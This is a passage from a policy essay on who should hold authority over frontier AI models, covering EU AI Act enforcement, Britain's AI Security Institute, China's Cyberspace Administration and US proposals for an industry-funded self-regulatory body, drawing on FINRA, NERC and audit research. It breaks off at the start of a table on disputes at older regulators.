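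The emergency power may be open to challenge. The Act's articles on models don't mention interim orders. The Commission created the power to issue them in an implementing regulation, which may fill in a law's details but not add to its essential powers. The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end breaches of competition law included a power to order temporary measures. That seems a good answer, but no court has applied it to AI. The emergency power also doesn't cover a developer that followed every rule but whose model turned out to be dangerous. In that case, the Commission would have to use the slower route through Article 93.

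### Fines and court review

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the few million dollars that California or New York could impose. The Commission doesn't need a judge or jury to approve the fine first. It sends the developer its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages, and then decides the case that its own staff have built. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

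The developer can then go to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. It has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. A case starts in the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, and doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless the judges order it.

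The developer and the public might never learn what the technical staff recommended. The developer has a right to see the evidence against it, but not the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the panel. A disagreement could therefore remain secret whether commissioners restricted a model that engineers had judged safe or ignored the engineers' warning about one. If they ignored a warning, there might also be no decision to challenge.

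### Who wrote the rules for models?

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. The AI Office organised the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025 and appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 proposal on frontier AI regulation.

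About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society groups could comment on successive drafts of the voluntary code, and member states followed the work through the AI Board. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised as privileged access. The chairs had reason to listen to developers, since the code would be of little use if nobody signed it. But the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the code had failed, so developers also had reason to compromise.

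The Commission and the AI Board judged the final text adequate in August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

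The code has developers make the first judgement on the central question of how much risk is too much. They must write their own criteria and justify them to the AI Office, which decides whether to accept their reasons. The office's engineers therefore have an important role, but a developer that disagrees with them can wait to see whether the Commission will support the engineers with a formal decision.

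The Commission has more direct control over which models the rules cover. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides. It can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from the panel.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either institution can extend that period by three months. The panel can advise on a new figure, but the EU treaties don't allow the legislature to let the panel adopt one. Unlike the Commission, the American under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act could raise the US threshold but not lower it.

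Member states had more control over the procedural rules, because a committee of national officials had to vote on them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that these officials would discuss the procedures in December 2025. In April 2026 CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, told the Commission that its draft needed "significant improvements". The Commission adopted the rules on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days before the rules took effect.

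### The first months of enforcement

The Commission also appointed the scientific panel late, in June 2026. The developers' duties had begun in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, but nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year.

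The AI Office has 145 staff, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, put the number working on enforcement at only about 35, which probably leaves out the safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but the money has to come from the EU's 2027 budget, which the Council and Parliament control. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

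In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but they were binding, because Article 91 requires providers to answer and Article 101 allows fines if they don't.

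One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The compliance team has only slightly more people than that. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, which seems right if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But the Act also protects copyright holders, and checking whether a company has published a summary takes far less work than testing a frontier model.

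The office prefers to settle problems informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. Engineers can probably learn more from a cooperative developer than from one whose lawyers check every answer. But informal talks leave little for outsiders to examine, and a developer can use them to delay formal action.

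When asked on 11 September about the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Until August 2027, however, the Commission can't use its full powers over models that were already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land. Few frontier models stay at the frontier that long, so this exemption matters less each month.

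### Would a separate agency be more independent?

The main objection to this arrangement is that the commissioners who would decide on a recall also manage the EU's relations with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 member states. According to press reports in September 2025, the Commission postponed a competition fine against Google by several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns about tariff talks with Washington. It then fined the company €2.95 billion.

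The pressure has continued. Soares reports that in 2026 the Commission announced another fine on Google, of €890 million, under a different digital law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Before the AI powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

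A separate agency, with its own board and a director whom commissioners couldn't move, would somewhat separate safety decisions from trade negotiators. The obstacle is a limit on delegation set in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme for sharing the cost of scrap metal among steel companies. The Court of Justice held that the Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion to make economic policy. EU lawyers have since applied the same limit to the Union's own agencies.

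The limit is looser than it once was. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, can ban short selling, or betting that a share's price will fall, when the practice threatens financial stability. Britain challenged this power, but the Court upheld it in 2014 because the law listed the conditions for using it, ESMA had to consult other bodies first, and a ban lasted no more than three months unless ESMA renewed it.

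By that reasoning, an AI agency could probably test models, demand documents and temporarily suspend a model on grounds listed in the statute. It might also be able to impose fines, as ESMA does on credit rating agencies, if the law specified in detail how to calculate them. But it could hardly have the final say on how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept in return for better AI, because *Meroni* reserves that kind of policy choice for the Commission. An agency could therefore take over the emergency decisions, where trade pressure would be most dangerous, while the Commission kept control of the standards and thresholds.

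The Commission replies that its digital laws apply equally to every company and aren't negotiable in trade talks. It fined Google twice despite American threats, which is good evidence that trade pressure doesn't always work. The fines are weaker evidence about cases the Commission never opens, which nobody outside can count. The Act doesn't require the Commission to explain publicly why it took no action on an alert from its own panel.

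An agency would also be slow to create and wouldn't be free of politics. The EU established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024, but it won't directly supervise banks until 2028. On the same timetable, an AI agency agreed in 2027 would begin direct supervision in about 2031, and in the meantime it would compete with the AI Office for the few specialists available. National governments usually dominate the boards of EU agencies, and some have domestic AI companies to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models while the legislature was negotiating the Act. Studies of European regulators differ on how much legal independence changes what officials do.

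A smaller reform, which could come sooner, would require the Commission to answer each alert in writing by a deadline and publish the answer with dangerous details removed. Commissioners would then find it harder to suppress a warning for the sake of a tariff deal. *Meroni* would not prevent this, since the Commission would still take every decision.

### Britain: testers who cannot stop a model

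Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025 without needing a vote in Parliament. Under voluntary agreements, developers let it test frontier models before release. It can report its findings to developers and ministers, and publish them. It has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a launch or fine anyone, and ministers have no powers designed for these purposes either.

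The institute's authority therefore comes from its expertise and developers' willingness to cooperate. That may be enough when a developer wants help finding flaws, but the institute's authority is weakest when the developer disagrees with the testers and a rival is about to launch.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the subject. On 14 September 2026, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Several regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety, currently apply their own laws to AI, but none is responsible for deciding whether a frontier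 model is safe to release.

Parliament would still have to decide where the institute's testers belong. If they joined the new regulator, they could quickly turn a bad test result into an order, but developers might volunteer less to people who can punish them. If they stayed in the department, the regulator would depend on a minister for its evidence. Putting them in the regulator seems better, provided the law also compels developers to give access, because the regulator would then rely less on what developers volunteer.

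### China: one institution with two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a state body that issues regulations and supervises companies. Its staff also serve as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, which Xi Jinping chairs. Official lists have placed the CAC among the organs of the party's Central Committee since a reorganisation in 2018. American and European debates centre on how far to separate a regulator from its political superiors. That question doesn't arise in the same way in China, because the CAC's leaders answer to the party leadership.

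The CAC's rank gives it an advantage over ministries, but it doesn't write AI rules alone. It issued China's main rules on generative AI in July 2023 together with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. The final text was noticeably milder than the draft the CAC had published that April, and it exempted AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public in China. Ministries that want a strong AI industry can evidently influence the rules.

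The CAC has more control over registration. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register the model. The CAC's provincial office examines the application first, and the national office then decides. In practice the company needs approval to launch, although the official term for registration means "filing".

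A 2024 technical document gives an idea of what the assessment involves. Companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they were meant to refuse. The document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The standards committee that wrote it works under the CAC's guidance, so one institution influences the standard, the test and the release decision.

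In China, registration depends on who can use a model, not how much computing power went into training it. A small public chatbot needs approval, while a far more capable model that a company uses only internally may not. The system gives officials close control over the model output that Chinese users see, but much less control over dangers that arise before a public launch.

Chinese companies can in principle sue a state agency over an unlawful decision, but they can't sue the Communist Party. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state agency and a party body, and Horsley (2022) argued in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* that this makes it unclear which legal limits apply to it. If the CAC declines to register a model, the developer has little practical choice but to change the model and apply again.

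## Can a private, industry-funded body hold the authority?

In the summer of 2026, Google executives and the US Treasury secretary were promoting a private organisation that the AI industry would pay for and help to govern. This is close to the opposite of China's system, which keeps every decision about a model inside the party and the state. Such a body, called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

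### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation funded mostly by fees from its more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that leaves FINRA usually has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

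FINRA's staff and committees draft a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC invites public comment and has at most 240 days to approve or reject most rules. If it misses the deadline, the rule takes effect. The SEC can also delete, add to or rewrite any FINRA rule on its own initiative, though it rarely does.

FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a breach, enforcement staff bring a case before a panel that normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

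FINRA's record as a watchdog is mixed. Its own 2009 review found that staff had missed warnings, some dating from 2003, about a multibillion-dollar fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. The SEC did no better. Its inspector general reported that examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997. The case therefore gives little reason to prefer either kind of regulator.

### The proposals of 2026

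Google backed the idea on 25 June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, FARO would set safety standards, review developers' procedures and oversee audits before release. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. But Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary, so FARO couldn't stop a developer that declined one.

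Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his own version on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and Hassabis wanted the body working by the end of the year. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass the review before release in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

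Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the day the agency opens (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Both men want binding checks on the most capable models eventually, but they disagree about whether the government alone should make the final decision.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump hadn't yet seen it.

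### What happened to Bessent's plan

In mid-September Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months developing an AI framework (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). He warned that "regulatory capture" by the large labs would stop innovation and urged Congress not to exempt them from liability (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He was responding partly to Amodei, who had asked for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies, which is different from immunity for the harm a model does. An SRO would need a similar waiver, because rivals who agree on when to release their products risk breaking antitrust law.

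Two weeks later the administration chose the White House Accord, a looser form of self-regulation in which no common body writes rules for the companies.

The SRO idea still had possible allies in government. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent among the members of the new task force, and Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up an SRO for safety and security standards. The article is about a think tank's advice, so this may have been a recommendation rather than the administration's intention. But Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the task force, has warned against companies using safety fears to obtain rules that keep out competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's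 AI Strategy*, 2026).

On 3 December the task force met the accord's signatories and agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of December. By the end of January, they are to set minimum internal standards, and a committee of each company's board is to complete a first compliance review. None of these steps creates a common regulator. With four weeks of the year left, Hassabis's deadline looked out of reach, and Bessent's plan had produced no institution. The task force's report, due around 1 February 2027, could revive the plan.

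### Mark Thomas's design

The corporate proposals leave out most of the details that determine who controls such a body. Thomas, who had worked at the Office of Management and Budget, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April and filled in many of those details in July. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them.

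| Decision | What the SRO would do | What the government supervisor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Give advice | Set the threshold and replace it with a better test |
| Rules | Staff draft them and the board approves them | Approve, reject or edit them, and write its own if the SRO fails to respond adequately |
| Testing | Staff test models and audit developers | Examine the SRO itself |
| Penalties | Order extra tests or stricter monitoring | Suspend models and impose large fines |
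| Appeals | Hear the first appeal | Hear the next one, before a federal court |
| Budget | Propose it | Approve it |
| Board | Elect and remove governors | Veto newly elected governors |

The supervisor would grow out of CAISI, which would leave NIST but could stay in the Commerce Department. Bessent's plan would have used the SEC as the supervisor. Thomas accepts that the SEC knows more than anyone about supervising SROs, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help design a biological weapon.

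Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors, so that no company owned a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the sitting independent governors. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

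The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute. If those companies sold $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million, twice what the June draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised for CAISI. Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so half the levy would pay for 100 engineers. No federal agency could offer such salaries under ordinary pay rules, and an SRO's ability to do so is the most convincing practical argument for one. In the earlier model, hiring these engineers raises the chance that somebody on the public's side understands a case before ruling on it.

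Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator the same funding and pay, but argues that it has never given a direct regulator this combination of freedoms and has repeatedly given it to SROs. That pattern is a political habit, which legislators could change.

Under the voting rules, three of the five industry governors could reject any candidate for the board's eight independent seats. If four independent governors left before anyone replaced them, industry would have a five-to-four majority. A statute could prevent this by keeping governors in office until their successors take over, or by letting an outside committee fill a seat after a few months. Even then, candidates would know they had to be acceptable to the companies they would oversee.

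Electing industry board members would also limit each company's influence less than it does in finance. Thousands of brokerage firms compete for a few seats on FINRA's board. If six companies trained frontier models and five seats were open, nearly every company could expect a seat.

### Would the board be independent of the president?

After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any agency that supervises an SRO. Thomas therefore looks for independence in the SRO's board, whose members the president couldn't fire. This is partly right, but how much independence the board provides depends on what the president wants.

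If the president wanted weaker rules, the supervisor could reject a strict testing standard, find the SRO's next draft inadequate and write a milder one. If the president wanted a particular developer stopped, the supervisor could suspend its model directly, whatever the SRO's testers had found. Requirements for public comment, stated reasons and court review would slow the supervisor down in both cases, but they wouldn't give the board the final decision.

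The board would still control who drafts the rules and runs the tests. A president could not dismiss or reassign an engineer for an unwelcome result. The statutory minimum levy would also make it hard to underfund the organisation. If the SRO could publish its findings, a supervisor that disagreed with them would have to do so in public. These arrangements would protect the staff's knowledge better than most federal employment now does, although the protection depends on a right to publish, which a supervisor could try to restrict on security grounds.

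The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows that a private body with its own income can still lose its independence if a government agency can remove its members. Congress created it in 2002 to regulate auditors, called it a private non-profit corporation and gave it its own fee income. But the SEC appoints and removes its members, and new SEC leadership forced out its chair in 2021 and again in 2025. Thomas's design avoids this weakness by leaving removal to the board itself.

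Even a board protected from the president can be overpowered by the industry. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes how OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within days he was back and the board was being replaced. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but most employees threatened to leave with him. An SRO that relied on developers for staff, models and computing power might have just as much trouble using its formal authority.

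### The limits on giving government power to a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts don't let Congress give private parties unsupervised power to regulate companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the trade. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which boards of producers proposed prices, because a government commission had the authority to approve, reject or change them.

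The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission subsidises phone and internet services with charges on telecommunications companies. A private company estimates the programme's costs each quarter, and the commission uses the estimates to set the charge. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the proposed charge takes effect. Critics said the commission simply approved whatever the company sent it. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decisions.

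The 14-day default is the part of the decision that helps an SRO. Congress could let safety rules take effect unless the supervisor objects by a deadline, as it does for FINRA, and so leave most rules to the SRO. The rest of the decision helps less, because estimating a subsidy programme's costs involves far less policy choice than deciding how dangerous a model may be. The commission also appoints the private company's board, whereas Thomas would not let his supervisor appoint the SRO's.

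*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerns enforcement. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier order tens of thousands of times and began an expedited proceeding to expel it, with the expulsion to take effect before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that expulsion before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court let the proceeding continue, though one judge would have stopped it. The ruling is preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

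A frontier developer has far fewer products than a brokerage has clients, so an SRO's refusal to certify a developer's only flagship model might do as much damage as expulsion. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, the government would probably have to review such a refusal before it took effect. An SRO is therefore poorly suited to hold emergency powers, and Thomas sensibly gives the supervisor the power to order suspensions after release. His requirement that models pass the SRO's tests before deployment is more open to challenge under *Alpine*.

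In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down its rulemaking power in 2022 because the commission could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress quickly gave the commission that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but held that the authority had too much freedom to investigate and punish. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis upheld the law. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*, without saying who was right.

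An SRO would also face the opposite risk, that courts would treat it as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the rail company Amtrak that way for constitutional purposes, although Congress had declared by statute that it wasn't. Congress had created Amtrak to pursue public goals, and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board. If courts saw an AI body the same way, *Slaughter* might require its governors to be removable.

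Giving the supervisor more power to choose governors and revise decisions makes the SRO less independent in practice, but it also lowers the risk that a court will strike down the SRO's rules on private delegation grounds. Thomas places most of the government's control over the SRO's decisions and little over who governs it. That seems the best available compromise, since courts have mainly asked whether officials can review what a private body does. But it leaves the SRO with effective authority only as long as the supervisor chooses not to intervene.

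History suggests that supervisors intervene more over time. A Cato Institute essay quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chair, who wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" while stock exchanges governed themselves. By 1975, failures had led Congress to widen the SEC's control over exchange rules and discipline. The essay predicts that an AI SRO would also come under tighter government control and gradually acquire the delays it was meant to avoid.

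### What electricity shows about industry drafting

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, another field where a technical mistake can harm millions of people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. The standards were largely voluntary in 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress made them compulsory in 2005.

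FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a subject, but it can't write a standard itself. Industry representatives vote on drafts, which normally need a two-thirds majority. In 2010 FERC concluded that this let companies vote down a change FERC had ordered. It made NERC adopt a procedure that lets NERC's board act when a ballot fails, and the board used it in 2024.

NERC has been slow when nobody set it a deadline. After a freeze disabled power plants in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, federal and NERC investigators recommended better protection against the cold. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state counted at least 246 deaths. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the investigators' recommendation. Texas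 regulators and plant owners share the blame, but setting compulsory standards was NERC's job.

NERC moved much faster when FERC ordered it to act. In March 2014, after gunmen had damaged an electrical substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November.

Both episodes support Thomas's backstop, under which the supervisor could demand a rule by a set date and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He argues that without this backstop, an industry's best strategy is to write one acceptable set of rules and stop. The threat works only if the supervisor has enough engineers to write a credible rule, so Congress couldn't save much money by leaving the supervisor weak.

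### Capture, secrecy and legitimacy

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, call a FINRA-style body a potentially reasonable answer, but their criticism of it is among the most detailed. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards agency on AI. The three worry about who pays, and note that even a board with a public majority can drift towards the industry as its members' interests change.

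Their remedy is to divide the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would evaluate the models. Developers would commit both money and access for several years at a time, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one or the other.

Thomas's levy answers part of this objection, because companies couldn't threaten to stop paying a charge fixed by law. But charging computing companies instead of developers changes the payers less than it seems to, because Google sells computing power and builds frontier models, and Amazon sells computing power and owns part of Anthropic. His licensed safety officers have a similar problem. They would approve evaluations while working for the developer, much as Boeing employees handled safety certification that aviation regulators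 had delegated to the company.

FINRA offers little guidance on secrecy because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body would have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies, and any test might reveal a new method of attack. If intelligence agencies controlled the results, the body could become an extension of those agencies without their legal safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish plain ratings, give detailed findings to the developer and classify only the most dangerous technical information.

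NERC's practice shows how easily secrecy can also protect companies. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of security standards but withheld the name of the utility, which reporters identified as Duke Energy. The following year NERC and FERC stopped publishing details of such violations because they said the details could help attackers. The concern was genuine, but the public could no longer judge whether the enforcement was any good.

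Legitimacy is harder to design. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies such as Japan and South Korea would accept an American body funded by American companies as an international judge, and they want reserved seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Tech Policy Press objects that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem", since a body devoted to catastrophic risk may leave out harms to workers or privacy. One reply is that other agencies can deal with those harms and that a narrow mandate makes an SRO easier to supervise, but this is persuasive only if those agencies have the necessary powers. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs, provided they don't replace public oversight.

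### Credit ratings and the trouble with choosing your judge

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit-rating business, in which the company selling a bond pays the agency that rates its safety. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

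The failure had several causes, including bad models of house prices, so it doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings. A better test comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers, and the gap closed after Standard & Poor's switched.

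This evidence counts less against a single SRO than its critics suggest. The credit-rating problem arises because bond issuers both pay the rating agency and choose it, so they can switch to a more generous one. A developer that disliked a single SRO's findings would have no other body to switch to. The problem applies more directly to plans with several competing verifiers.

### Licensed competitors instead of one body

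Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known plan of that kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators that could show they would achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete on cost and method, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are based partly on this idea, but they have less power to give orders than the private regulators would.

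Competition should reward a regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour. A monopoly SRO has little reason to look for one, and if its tests miss a flaw, they could miss it in every model. But the plan relies on the government to measure outcomes, which exposes a bad regulator quickly only if accidents are frequent. If a catastrophe is likely once in 50 years, a lax regulator could keep its licence for decades and win most of the clients.

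Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found signs of that problem in credit ratings. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies issued more generous ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Increased competition lowered quality, apparently because it weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations.

Audits can become much more accurate when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with plants that had to commission pollution audits. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings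 checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The state could check a chimney reading by taking another one, but checking a test for deception in a frontier model is much harder. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against letting developers hire their own verifiers.

The Cato Institute essay suggests mixing the two systems. Specialised private bodies would each answer to an agency with expertise in their field, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking and the health department for biological risks. CAISI would set the threshold for coverage and a minimum standard for all evaluations. Only the government could order a model suspended or a developer excluded. This fits the court decisions well because private bodies would test models and leave coercion to officials.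 But a single general-purpose model can raise all of these risks, so its developer might face several reviews, and two bodies could both miss a danger that fell between their fields.

Under the version of SB 813 that California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This arrangement largely avoids the private delegation problem because certification is voluntary. However, it also gives developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, and the future victims of lax certification have no say in that choice.

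The 2025 text of AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, required auditors to enrol with the state, let the public report misconduct and restricted auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit. A register would show officials who had approved a model that later failed, but developers would still choose their auditors. Neither text used Gujarat's most effective safeguards, random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund.

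## What happened at other regulators when experts and their superiors disagreed?

The best evidence on these disputes comes from agencies that regulate older technologies, because no democracy has run a frontier model regulator with binding powers for more than a few months. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. At all three, superiors can overrule the experts who study a product.

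| Dispute | What staff or advisers wanted | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
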